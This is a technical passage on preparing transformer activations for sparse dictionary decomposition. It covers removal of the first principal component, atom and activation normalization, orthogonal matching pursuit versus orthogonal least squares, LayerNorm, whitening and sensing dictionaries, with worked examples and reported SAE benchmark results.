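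The stored coefficient c gives the bypass a small advantage, which explains only part of the improvement. With 63 atoms plus c, the SAEs kept 68–80% of their gain in reconstruction outside PC1 in three models, and 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The choice of direction also matters. In crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct two activations at once, removing PC1 raised recurrence from 3–4% to 83–93%, while removing a random direction left it below 4%.

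The gains in recurrence come from training new atoms on y. If someone removes PC1 but keeps an old dictionary, its tiles can reintroduce PC1. For example, if y = (0, 5) and pursuit picks t₁ with coefficient 4, the new remainder is (−2.4, 1.8), and a later pick has to correct the −2.4 along PC1, where y had no component.

Projecting PC1 out of the atoms as well prevents this. For OMP, selecting v before the first round and including it in every refit is equivalent and leaves the atoms unchanged. The remainder then stays perpendicular to v, and each atom's score depends only on its part outside PC1. Rescaling the projected atoms to length one changes which atoms are picked, and for atoms almost parallel to PC1 it mostly amplifies noise.

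**Ignoring aligned atoms afterwards** requires no new decomposition. Delisle and Tan excluded all atoms with a squared cosine of at least 0.01 from the importance ranking, which removed 0.7 to 3.9% of the atoms in use. Of the 50 most important remaining atoms, 77.5 to 96% recurred. The cutoff also removes some atoms by chance, especially in small models. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, about 2.4% of random directions would exceed it.

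This remedy removes the atoms that describe the spike from the list, but it doesn't recover the picks used on them. If 63 of 64 atoms describe the spike, only one is left. The coefficients of the remaining atoms may also be distorted, as with u in the earlier example. Deleting the aligned atoms before pursuit is worse if the spike is still in the activation, because no remaining atom would have a cosine of more than 0.1 with the spike, which is the case that needs more than 900 picks.

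### When the removed direction carries meaning

Removing PC1 before pursuit can hide something the model uses. To find out what PC1 contributes, Delisle and Tan edited it inside the running model. They replaced each token's coefficient on PC1 either with the overall average or with the average for tokens at the same position. The table gives the prediction loss in nats:

| Model | No change | Overall average | Average for the position |
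|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

In the first three models, the coefficient seems to contain little that the model needs beyond the token's position, and the relevant part of position is probably just whether the token comes first. In Pythia-6.9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the coefficient also contains other information that the model needs. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this fits the finding that later tokens spike too.

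A direction can be essential to the model without describing the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* compares the normalized vectors of spiking tokens, which are nearly constant, to additional model parameters. PC1 also seems to contain little information about topic or sentiment. Delisle and Tan trained linear classifiers on activations averaged over each text, for four tasks including sorting news articles and recognizing emotions. Removing PC1 changed the average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in all eight models.

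Removing PC1 does lose some other information. Without it, a linear regression explained 68% of the variance in token position in Gemma-2-9B, down from 97%, and 19% of the variance in next-token surprisal in Llama-3.1-8B, down from 55%. Someone who studies attention sinks or how models track position should therefore keep PC1 as a named atom or report c along with the selected atoms.

Removing both the mean and the first principal component (PC1) can improve or worsen comparisons between activations, depending on the task. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used activations to find matching entries in different databases and formal languages. They measured success by the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct match always comes first. In Gemma-2-9B, removing both raised the score from 0.65 to 0.76 for matching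 Chinese terms with English ones, made almost no difference for program code, and lowered the score from 0.21 to 0.15 for matching theorems between the proof languages Lean 4 and Metamath. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing PC1 from that of removing the mean.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) makes the strongest case against discarding atoms too freely. Dense atoms are active on more than 10% of tokens, and some researchers regard them as training artifacts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense atoms from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned far fewer dense atoms than the original. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense atoms did not have this effect, so the dense atoms evidently reflect something in the activations.

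Many of them also have recognizable functions. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text; some respond to nouns, verbs and other content words; and others favor next tokens that begin with a certain letter. One pair affects how certain the model's predictions are. A filter that deletes atoms just for being frequently active would remove all of these.

The case is weaker for atoms along PC1. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found one pair of atoms with nearly opposite directions that reconstructs most of PC1, but they could not readily interpret the pair. Most other dense atoms had little overlap even with the first five principal components, so removing PC1 would leave those atoms largely intact. The researchers explain less than half of the dense atoms, and their interpretations come mainly from one model.

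Dense atoms often come in opposite pairs, because an SAE with nonnegative coefficients needs two atoms to cover both signs of a direction. Nonnegative pursuit also needs both, but ordinary pursuit can use either atom with a negative coefficient, so a concept may appear under one label on some tokens and the opposite label on others. Keeping only one atom of each pair avoids this.

In layers without spikes, PC1 is the direction in which ordinary tokens differ most. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds 11% of the variance, 96% of the most important atoms recurred without any treatment, and removing PC1 lowered this to 92%. Before removing PC1, a user can recompute it without the tokens with the largest activation norms. If its direction and share of the variance hardly change, it doesn't come from spikes and should stay in the activation.

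## Normalizing activations and atoms

Normalization can mean rescaling the atoms or the activations. An atom's length helps determine whether pursuit picks it. An activation's length doesn't affect which atoms are picked if pursuit runs for a fixed number of rounds, but it does affect stopping rules, the estimated mean and any dictionary learned from the activations.

### Atoms of unequal length

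The score ⟨d, r⟩ is proportional to the length of d, so doubling an atom's length doubles its score without making it a better match. For example, if x = (3, 2) and the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 2), the scores are 3 and 4. OMP therefore picks the second atom first, which leaves a squared error of 9, while the first atom would have left 4. Scaling the second atom to unit length, (0, 1), lowers its score to 2, so OMP picks the first atom instead.

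Plain MP also subtracts the wrong multiple of an atom d unless d has length one. It uses the score ⟨d, r⟩ as the coefficient, but the multiple of d closest to the remainder r has the coefficient ⟨d, r⟩ / ‖d‖². In the example, subtracting 4 · (0, 2) from x leaves (3, −6), and the squared error rises from 13 to 45. OMP avoids this increase by refitting the coefficients, but it still picks the wrong atom.

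Dividing every atom by its length solves both problems. To get coefficients for the original atoms, a user then divides each coefficient by its atom's original length. SAE decoder directions often have length one already, for example because Delisle and Tan rescale them after every training step. Vocabulary directions differ in length unless the user rescales them, and these differences may have helped some tokens rank high in Dawlah and colleagues' results.

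### Orthogonal least squares

Orthogonal least squares (OLS) is a greedy method whose picks don't depend on atom length at all. Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues (2011), in *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares*, compare it with OMP. In each round, OLS tries out every remaining atom and picks the one with the smallest error after refitting:

pick = argmin over i of ‖r after refitting with S and i‖²

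where S is the set of atoms selected so far. Stretching an atom only shrinks its coefficient, so the error stays the same.

The rule can also be written in terms of d̃ᵢ, the part of atom dᵢ that is orthogonal to all selected atoms. Since the remainder is orthogonal to the selected atoms too, ⟨dᵢ, r⟩ equals ⟨d̃ᵢ, r⟩, and the two methods compare

OMP: |⟨d̃ᵢ, r⟩|  
OLS: |⟨d̃ᵢ, r⟩| / ‖d̃ᵢ‖

So scaling all atoms to length one doesn't remove every effect of length from OMP. If an atom overlaps with the selected ones, its d̃ᵢ is short, and OMP scores it too low. Suppose the atoms are d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and d₃ = (0, 0, 1), and x = 6d₁ + 5d₂ + 2d₃ = (10, 3, 2). OMP and OLS both pick d₁ first, which leaves (0, 3, 2). OMP then scores d₂ at 1.8 and d₃ at 2, so it picks d₃, the atom with the smallest coefficient. OLS divides 1.8 by 0.6, the length of d̃₂, to get 3, so it picks d₂.

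When the atoms are nearly orthogonal, every ‖d̃ᵢ‖ stays close to 1, and OMP and OLS mostly agree. Raw stored activations are far from orthogonal because they all contain the mean. Centering them reduces their overlap, so the two methods differ less.

Soussen and colleagues proved that Tropp's exact recovery condition guarantees that OLS finds the right atoms, as it does for OMP. They also proved that in some dictionaries, OMP can't recover certain sets of atoms, whatever the coefficients, and that this can't happen with OLS. In their simulations neither method was always better, but on correlated dictionaries OLS could take fewer rounds to reach the point where the remaining picks are guaranteed to be right.

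OLS requires more computation than OMP because in each round it in principle solves a least-squares problem for every remaining atom, while OMP solves only one. With 16,384 atoms and 64 rounds, that is about a million problems instead of 64, although implementations reduce the work by updating earlier results. OLS can also pick near-duplicates of atoms already selected. If ‖d̃ᵢ‖ is 0.05 and the OLS score is 2, the new atom gets a coefficient of 40, and the atom it resembles gets roughly −40 to compensate. Excluding atoms with a very short d̃ᵢ prevents this.

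### Why an activation's length doesn't change the picks

Multiply an activation x by a positive number α. At the start, the remainder is αr instead of r. Every score is then α times as large, so the same atom wins. MP subtracts αsⱼdⱼ instead of sⱼdⱼ, which leaves

αr − αsⱼdⱼ = α(r − sⱼdⱼ)

The new remainder is again α times the old one, so the same argument applies to the next round, and to every round after that. For OMP, the refit satisfies

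‖αx − D_S(αa)‖ = α‖x − D_S a‖

so the best coefficients are also α times the old ones. After k rounds, both versions of the activation have the same atoms, and only the coefficients differ, by the factor α. The proof also covers nonnegative pursuit, because a positive factor doesn't change any signs, and OLS.

Vompa (2026) makes the same point about single-pass concept readout in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*. Scaling the activation multiplies a concept's own contribution to its score and the interference from other concepts by the same factor.

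The proof applies only to scaling the vector that pursuit starts from. If pursuit starts from x − m, where m is a mean, scaling x changes the direction of x − m and can change which atoms pursuit picks. SAE encoders with nonzero biases aren't scale-invariant either, because the biases don't grow with the activation.

### What token length does change

Many implementations stop when the remainder is shorter than a fixed threshold, so longer activations get more atoms. If each pick leaves 95.4% of the remainder's length, as in the earlier example with β = 0.3, an activation twice as long needs about 15 more picks. A threshold on the relative error ‖r‖ / ‖x‖ removes this dependence, but it works badly on spiking tokens. In the earlier spike example, the spike has a length of 2,977 and the content has a length of 48, so a 5% threshold would produce a description of only the spike.

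A fixed error threshold also affects which activations enter a dictionary. Leask and colleagues apparently don't rescale activations before checking whether their error is large enough to add them as new ITDA atoms, so longer activations are added more easily. Suppose two activations have lengths 10 and 100, and the current dictionary reconstructs both with a relative error of 0.3. Their squared errors are 9 and 900, so with a threshold of 100 only the longer one becomes an atom. Scaling that atom to length one then removes the evidence that it was added because of its length. Dividing the squared error by ‖x‖² would give 0.09 for both activations, so they would be treated equally.

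In the published listing of the ITDA training loop, new atoms keep their original length until the end of each batch. If the code used these atoms to decompose later tokens in the same batch, the long atoms would have an unfair advantage. According to the accompanying text, identical tokens in one batch can both become atoms, which suggests that the code compares the whole batch with the old dictionary and avoids the problem. This is worth checking before reusing the loop.

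Dictionaries trained by minimizing squared error depend on length in a similar way. At the same relative error, an activation ten times as long contributes a hundred times as much to the loss. In the artificial data set with a spike on the first token of each text, 1% of tokens have activations about 30 times as long as the rest, so they would account for about 90% of the loss. Normalizing the activations gives every token the same weight.

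Normalizing also limits how much tokens with large-norm activations can shift the mean, since each token then contributes a unit vector. The mean of the normalized activations points in the same direction as the first step of Weiszfeld's algorithm for the geometric median, started from zero.

Dividing all activations by the same constant, by contrast, keeps the ratios between token lengths, so it has none of these effects except that it requires a new threshold.

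### The order of centering and normalizing

Centering and normalizing each token give different results depending on which comes first. Take two tokens, x₁ = (8, 6) and x₂ = (30, 40), with lengths 10 and 50:

| Order | Mean | Result for x₁ | Result for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalize, then center | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| Center, then normalize | (19, 23) | (−0.54, −0.84) | (0.54, 0.84) |

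If we normalize before centering, x₁ has more of coordinate 1 than average and less of coordinate 2. If we center first, x₁ has less than average of both, because it is the token with the smaller norm. An atom along coordinate 1 therefore gets a positive score on x₁ when we normalize first and a negative score when we center first, so nonnegative pursuit would accept it only when we normalize first.

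Centering before normalizing treats differences in activation length as part of the content, which makes sense if length is meaningful in that layer. If lengths vary mainly because of spikes, normalizing first is safer, and the mean must then be computed from the normalized activations. By the proof above, normalizing again at the end doesn't change which atoms matching pursuit picks.

With an SAE dictionary, the choice of scaling was already made during training. Suppose an SAE was trained on activations scaled to length 48, and its decoder bias contains a mean of length 30. If the raw activations are ten times as long, their mean has length 300. Subtracting the bias removes only a tenth of that mean, and pursuit has to reconstruct the rest with atoms. The activation should therefore be scaled as in training before the bias is subtracted.

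### LayerNorm and RMSNorm as preprocessing

Transformers normalize activations themselves, and a user can apply the same operation before pursuit. The two common versions are

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − x̄·1) / s + b

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / (‖x‖ / √m)

Here x̄ is the average of the token's own m coordinates, s is their standard deviation, and 1 is the vector of ones. The model learns the gains g and the offset b, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Without g and b, both versions give every token a length of √m.

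LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates, x̄, from each of them, which projects out the all-ones direction. This differs from centering on the dataset mean because it removes only that mean's component along the all-ones direction. In the artificial data set with an offset of 30 in one of 100 coordinates, x̄ is about 0.3, so the subtraction lowers the offset only to 29.7, and γ stays at about 3. LayerNorm therefore hardly helps with a large shared mean, though it does help with spikes, because its rescaling removes their extreme length.

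The gains change the inner product. For a fixed atom d,

⟨d, g ⊙ x⟩ = Σ gⱼdⱼxⱼ

so a gain of 0.1 on an outlier coordinate reduces its influence on the score tenfold. This resembles dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, except that the model learned the factors for its own purposes. Pursuit after the gains needs atoms from the same space. If the atoms describe directions in the residual stream, the user has to multiply them by g too and then rescale them to length one.

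### COMP and the direction that CLIP ignores

Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP) is an example of preprocessing that matches what the network reads. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain the attention heads of CLIP's image model by decomposing their weights rather than their activations. For each head, the method multiplies the matrices through which the head reads from and writes to the residual stream, then splits the product into singular vectors, the directions along which the head reads or writes most strongly. COMP approximates each singular vector by a nonnegative sum of a few text embeddings.

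In this model, LayerNorm comes before every block and before the final projection, so no later step can read the all-ones component of the residual stream. *From Weights to Concepts* removes this component from the weights by subtracting the mean from each column of the matrices that read from the stream and from each row of those that write to it. It also multiplies the LayerNorm gains into the reading matrices.

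For activations from a LayerNorm model, the equivalent step is to project the all-ones direction out of both the activation and the atoms, then rescale the atoms. Otherwise pursuit may select atoms to fit a component that LayerNorm removes. RMSNorm doesn't remove this direction, so in models that use it, such as Llama and Qwen, the projection would discard a component the network can use. This justification is based only on the architecture, so it doesn't establish how often the step changes which atoms are selected.

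Before running COMP, Gentile and colleagues map the singular vectors into CLIP's embedding space. As in SpLiCE, they then subtract separate means from the image and text sides and rescale everything to length one. In ordinary OMP, the last rescaling would matter only for the concepts, since they are the atoms. In COMP it matters for the singular vectors too, because the score has a second term:

score(d) = ⟨d, r⟩ + λ · (average of ⟨d, dⱼ⟩ over the selected atoms dⱼ)

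The second term favors concepts similar to those already selected, which is meant to make the explanation more coherent, but it doesn't grow with the length of the vector being decomposed. With λ = 0.3, a value used in the experiments, a candidate with an inner product of 0.20 and an average similarity of 0.1 to the selected atoms scores 0.23. A second candidate, with values of 0.15 and 0.6, scores 0.33, so COMP selects it. If the remainder were ten times as long, the scores would be 2.03 and 1.68, and COMP would select the first candidate instead. COMP therefore needs inputs of equal length. For the same reason, similarity counts for more in later rounds, when the remainder is shorter.

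### Experiments with normalized activations

The clearest evidence against relying on normalization comes from SAEs. On layer 24 of the protein model ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that LayerNorm with rescaling to √m reduced the share of unused atoms from about 75% to about 20%, but the SAE recovered fewer biological concepts than one trained without any preprocessing. Centering improved both measures. On artificial data with γ = 40, LayerNorm did not solve the problem of unused atoms and made the learned directions less accurate, while centering kept the share of unused atoms below 6% at all learning rates tested.

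A likely reason for the drop in unused atoms is that normalization makes the mean shorter in absolute terms, which lets the decoder bias learn it faster. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 have a similar γ, and both started with about 98% of atoms unused. After the same amount of training, the share had fallen to 83% in ESM3 but was still 98% in AlphaFold3, which has a much longer raw mean. This explanation applies only to training. In pursuit on a fixed dictionary, rescaling a token can't change which atoms are picked, so normalization alone would not reduce the mean's influence.

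Normalization can make a much larger difference to the measured error. For one of OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, Delisle and Tan compared the content error, which leaves out PC1, with the total error. The content error was 10.9 times as large in the original space and 1.03 times as large in the normalized space, where this SAE was trained. If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, these ratios imply that PC1 holds about 91% of the variance before normalization and 3% after it. The ratio is lower after normalization because a few tokens with large activation norms no longer dominate the total variance, not because the atoms are better, since the dictionary is the same in both cases.

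Leaving out those tokens has nearly the same effect on the ratio. When Delisle and Tan did this for SAEs trained on Qwen models, the ratio fell from 92–220 to about 1.03.

However, normalization doesn't replace removing PC1. A spiking token still points along PC1 after rescaling, and pursuit still uses the same picks on it. In the crosscoder experiments, important atoms recurred much less often with normalized inputs than with PC1 removed.

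Vompa tested a pursuit-based method directly on artificial activations with known atoms. Each activation was a sum of up to 49 of 1,024 random directions in 128 dimensions, with or without added noise. Vompa trained MP-SAEs, one-pass TopK SAEs and SAEs with repeated corrections, then used F1 scores to measure how well the active atoms matched the true ones. The results were similar with and without RMSNorm, as scale invariance would suggest, although training could still have made a difference. The test is also easy for unnormalized activations, because the data contain no large offset or spikes, and all test activations in a given condition have the same number of active atoms, so their lengths vary little.

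Vompa also trained SAEs on layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, with 32 active atoms per token. The MP-SAE and the TopK SAE both explained about 99.9% of the variance, but replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 0.041 with the MP-SAE and by 0.100 with the TopK SAE. Vompa attributes this difference to pursuit's ability to subtract extreme values before they distort the estimates for weaker concepts. The nearly equal explained variance also fits the pattern in GPT-2, where the total error is a poor indicator of the content.

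### What the coefficients lose

After normalization, a coefficient measures a concept's strength relative to the length of the activation, rather than its absolute strength. Suppose a concept has a coefficient of 5 on two tokens whose activations have lengths 50 and 3,000. After scaling both activations to length one, the coefficients are 0.1 and 0.0017, and the concept seems almost absent from the second token. Multiplying each coefficient by the original length restores the 5, which requires saving the length of every activation before normalizing.

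Either of the two numbers can be more useful, depending on the question. In a pre-norm model, the concept is much weaker in the next block's input for the token with the longer activation. But in the unnormalized stream, the same update rotates a long activation less than a short one, so the length indicates how easily later layers can change what the token represents.

Discarding the length can also hide which tokens spike. If the user normalizes after centering, the lost length is the token's distance from the mean. A token with little content of its own then gets coefficients as large as those of a token with a lot, and noise can look like a strongly active concept.

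## Whitening activations and atoms

Normalizing gives every token the same length, but the activations still vary much more in some directions than in others. Atoms along those directions get the largest scores on most tokens. Whitening removes this imbalance. It multiplies the centered activation by a matrix W, chosen so that the results have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations between coordinates. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations (earlier formulas used the symbol for sums), W has to satisfy

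WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

### The whitened score

The atoms have to go through the same map. If x − μ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂, then W(x − μ) = c₁Wd₁ + c₂Wd₂, so the coefficients stay the same only if W acts on both sides. W also changes the atoms' lengths, so each Wd has to be scaled back to length one. For a remainder r, the score becomes

⟨Wd, Wr⟩ / ‖Wd‖ = dᵀΣ⁻¹r / √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

and pursuit picks the atom with the largest absolute value.

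In the first round, this score has a standard deviation of 1 across tokens for every atom, because the variance of dᵀΣ⁻¹s is dᵀΣ⁻¹d. A score of 3 is therefore three standard deviations from the average for any atom. Raw scores are far less comparable across atoms. In the middle layer of GPT-2, where PC1 holds 97% of the variance, the raw score of an atom along PC1 has a standard deviation about 160 times that of an atom along an average other direction.

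Whitening overcorrects if the atoms are not rescaled. For an atom along coordinate j, the whitened score is rⱼ/σⱼ, the remainder's value in standard deviations. Skipping the rescaling would mean dividing by σⱼ a second time, giving rⱼ/σⱼ², which is ten times larger for a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1.

Many matrices satisfy WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. With V as the matrix of principal components and Λ as the diagonal matrix of their variances, the two most common choices are

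PCA whitening: W = Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀ

ZCA whitening: W = V Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀ

As Feucht (2026) explains in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, ZCA whitening is PCA whitening followed by a rotation back to the original axes, and any other rotation would whiten the data too. Pursuit returns the same atoms and coefficients whichever rotation is used, because its score depends on Σ⁻¹ but not on the choice of whitening matrix W.

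Dividing each dimension by its own standard deviation is whitening with Σ replaced by its diagonal. It equals full whitening only if the dimensions are uncorrelated. Massive activations make the affected dimensions correlated because they spike together. Two dimensions with a correlation of 0.99, each scaled to variance 1, still have a variance of 1.99 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.01 along (1, −1).

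### A case where whitening helps and one where it hurts

Let the three coordinates be uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1. The token's content is s = (4, 3, 0), and the dictionary contains the atoms a = (0.96, 0, 0.28) and b = (0, 1, 0).

| Atom | Raw score | Whitened score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3.84 | 0.13 |
| b | 3 | 3 |

Ordinary pursuit picks atom a because of the 4 in the first coordinate. But that coordinate often reaches 10, so a value of 4 barely distinguishes this token from others. The 3 in the second coordinate is three standard deviations from the average, so whitened pursuit picks atom b.

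Now suppose the standard deviations are 1, 1 and 0.1, and the third coordinate contains only noise. The content is s = (0, 3, 0.4), and the atoms lie along the second and third axes. Their raw scores are 3 and 0.4, so ordinary pursuit correctly picks the atom on the second axis. Whitening leaves that atom's score at 3 but raises the other's to 4, so whitened pursuit picks the noise.

A ridge prevents this by adding a constant ε to every variance, replacing Σ with Σ + εI, so that whitening amplifies no direction by more than 1/√ε. With ε = 1, the concept scores 2.12 and the noise scores 0.40. Any ε above about 0.008 gives the correct choice here, and any ε below about 170 keeps the choice correct in the first example. As ε grows, the ranking approaches that of ordinary pursuit.

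Whitening also limits massive activations. If a coordinate spikes on a fraction p of tokens and the spikes account for nearly all its variance, a spike's height after whitening is about

√((1 − p) / p)

which doesn't depend on its original height. In the earlier example with a value of 3,000 on the first of every 128 tokens, the spike shrinks to about 11, while the content keeps its length of about 48. Even a dictionary without a matching atom could no longer spend all its picks on the spike. The cost falls on the other 127 tokens. Their ordinary variation along that coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.004, so pursuit hardly notices it.

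### The procedure

1. Estimate the center and Σ from a sample of tokens.
2. Choose a ridge ε and compute W from Σ + εI, for example W = (Λ + εI)^(−1/2) Vᵀ.
3. Center the activation and multiply it by W. Multiply each atom by W and scale it to length one.
4. Run pursuit.
5. Divide each coefficient by the length its atom had after multiplication by W, or refit the coefficients in the original space.

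Small samples make the estimate of Σ unreliable in low-variance directions, where whitening depends on it most. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2026) used 32,768 tokens for a Gemma-2-2B layer with 2,304 dimensions, about 14 tokens per dimension. Even if all true variances were 1, according to random-matrix theory, the variances estimated from that many independent tokens would range from about 0.54 to 1.60, and whitening would stretch some directions 1.7 times as much as others because of sampling error alone. Delisle and Tan used 200,000 tokens.

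They set the ridge ε to λ₁/10,000, where λ₁ is the variance along PC1. In the noise example, this rule would give ε = 0.0001, which is too small to correct the pick. In a layer dominated by PC1, it can make ε so large that most directions stay unwhitened. ε is therefore worth comparing with the variances of the other components before use.

The last step matters because the two ways of refitting can disagree. Refitting in whitened space minimizes ‖W(x − μ − D_S a)‖², which penalizes errors in low-variance directions more heavily. If the activation is an exact sum of the selected atoms, both refits return the same coefficients. Otherwise they can differ a lot. In the first example above, b gets a coefficient of 3, which leaves (4, 0, 0). If pursuit then adds a, the results are:

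| Refit | Coefficient of a | Squared error, original space | Squared error, whitened space |
|---|---|---|---|
| a not used | 0 | 16 | 0.16 |
| In whitened space | 0.44 | 12.8 | 0.14 |
| In the original space | 3.84 | 1.25 | 1.16 |

A coefficient of 3.84 removes most of the 4 but leaves −1.08 in the third coordinate of the remainder, which is a large error for that coordinate. In the whitened refit, the coefficient of a is small because the activation lacks a's third coordinate. The whitened refit is more consistent for interpreting the coefficients, since it uses the same criterion as selection. If the reconstruction is going back into the model, refitting in the original space is usually better, because a small error there keeps the activation closer to its real value.

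If pursuit selects atoms by their whitened scores but refits in the original space, it can pick the same atom again. The refit makes the remainder orthogonal to the selected atoms in the original space, but their whitened scores may still be nonzero. Excluding atoms that are already selected avoids this.

### Sensing dictionaries

Signal processing has a general theory of selecting atoms with one set of vectors and reconstructing the signal with another. Schnass and Vandergheynst (2008), in *Dictionary preconditioning for greedy algorithms*, split pursuit into a sensing step, which finds the next atom, and a reconstruction step. Overlap between atoms causes errors in the sensing step, so they used a separate dictionary for sensing and kept the original atoms for reconstruction.

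Each sensing vector ψ must satisfy ⟨ψ, d⟩ = 1 with its own atom d. Ruetz and Schnass (2020), in *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation*, looked for the vectors that otherwise respond as little as possible to the other atoms, counting frequently used atoms more heavily. Their solution is

ψ = M⁻¹d / (dᵀM⁻¹d), with M = p₁d₁d₁ᵀ + p₂d₂d₂ᵀ + …

where pᵢ is the probability that a signal uses atom i. If the coefficients are all equally large and have random signs, M is proportional to the covariance of the signals. Putting Σ in its place gives the score

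dᵀΣ⁻¹r / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

The sensing score differs from the whitened score only in having no square root in the denominator, but this can change which atom is picked. The sensing score is the coefficient that a whitened least-squares fit would give the atom on its own. The whitened score divides that coefficient by its typical fluctuation across tokens. In the noise example, the sensing scores are 3 for the concept and 0.4 for the other atom, so a sensing dictionary picks the concept without any ridge. In the other example, the scores are 0.44 for a and 3 for b, so it correctly picks b.

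This makes the sensing score attractive when small coefficients are likely to be noise. But a concept whose coefficients are always small may be just as meaningful, and the whitened score gives it a better chance of being picked. Ruetz and Schnass found that sensing dictionaries improved OMP in simulations with several dictionaries and distributions of atom use. They used the version with the square root for basis pursuit, which minimizes the sum of absolute coefficients instead of picking atoms one at a time. These tests used artificial signals, so they don't show how either score performs on transformer activations.

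### Why whitening can separate the true atoms

Suppose the network builds its activations from as many atoms as there are dimensions, with uncorrelated strengths of variance 1. If D is the matrix of these atoms, the covariance is Σ = DDᵀ, and therefore

DᵀΣ⁻¹D = I

After whitening, the atoms are orthogonal, however much they overlapped before. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6 in the original space and 0 in whitened space. When atoms are orthogonal, matching pursuit correctly decomposes any activation that is an exact sum of them.

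Sarawatula and Klindt illustrated a related effect with two atoms in two dimensions. They mixed sparse sources through a random dictionary and evaluated about a million candidate dictionaries, covering all pairs of directions on a fine grid. Without whitening, the dictionaries that gave the sparsest codes were not the ones closest to the true dictionary, but after whitening they mostly were.

Whitening can't make all the atoms orthogonal when there are more atoms than dimensions, as in most dictionaries for language models. If the atoms' strengths are uncorrelated and have equal variance, whitening still balances the dictionary as a whole, in the sense that the atoms' squared scores, before the atoms are rescaled, add up to the squared length of the whitened activation, whatever its direction. This doesn't restore the recovery guarantees, because individual pairs of atoms can remain very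 similar.

The result also fails when concepts occur together. Suppose two orthogonal atoms have strengths with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. After whitening, the cosine between the atoms is −0.8. If both strengths are 1, each atom scores 0.33, while an atom that appears alone with strength 1 scores 1.67. A concept therefore scores five times as high without the other concept as with it. The score measures how unusual the concept's presence is given everything else in the activation, which can differ from how strongly the network represents it.

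### Benchmark results for whitened SAEs

Sarawatula and Klindt ran the broadest test of whitening, using SAEs with 16,384 or 65,536 atoms. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, using activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M or layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They tried three sparsity penalties for ReLU SAEs, which penalize the sum of the coefficients, and 80 or 160 active atoms for TopK SAEs. For every setting, they trained one SAE on ordinary activations and one on PCA-whitened activations, with the same data in the same order.

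They evaluated the SAEs on SAEBench, a standard benchmark whose reliability is a separate question. Sparse probing measures how accurately a single atom can classify texts, across 35 yes-or-no tasks. Two other scores measure disentanglement by removing 20 atoms. Spurious correlation removal tests whether removing them can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify professions. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing the atoms for one class harms only the classifier for that class.

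| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Preserved model performance | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

Sparse probing improved by about 7% with both types of SAE. The disentanglement scores rose significantly only for ReLU SAEs, by 54% and 372%. The 372% increase looks large mainly because the starting value was so low, and even the whitened ReLU SAEs stayed below the ordinary TopK SAEs on both scores. Explained variance fell by about 5% and preserved model performance fell by 2 to 3%. All of these drops were significant.

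Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that ReLU SAEs benefit more because they can spread a concept over a varying number of atoms, while TopK SAEs always use the same number. They also suspect that whitened SAEs use some of their capacity on noise, as in the second example above. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them separately. The study covers one middle layer in each of two small models.

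The results are hard to transfer to pursuit because of how the SAEs were trained. The encoder worked on whitened activations, but the reconstruction was unwhitened before the loss compared it with the original activation. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) point out in *Shaped SAEs* that a TopK SAE can absorb linear maps like these into its encoder and decoder. Apart from constraints on the lengths of its atoms, an SAE without whitening could therefore have learned the same function, so whitening probably helped mainly by changing the course of training. Pursuit on a fixed dictionary can't absorb W, so whitening directly changes which atoms it picks, which can help or hurt.

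### Layers with very few active directions

Whitening makes the clearest difference where a few components hold nearly all the variance even after centering and normalizing, as in the genomic model Evo1. Simon and colleagues measured the share of atoms in an untrained TopK SAE that never fired at layer 14:

| Preprocessing | Unused atoms |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Centering | 73% |
| Centering and scaling each dimension | 49% |
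| Centering and PCA whitening | 0% |

After centering, atoms aligned with the dominant components still had an advantage. The median variance of an atom's raw score, dᵀΣd, was 2.9 times as high among the atoms that fired as among the others. Whitening removes this advantage by giving all atoms the same score variance. Scaling each dimension was less effective because it left the correlations between dimensions in place.

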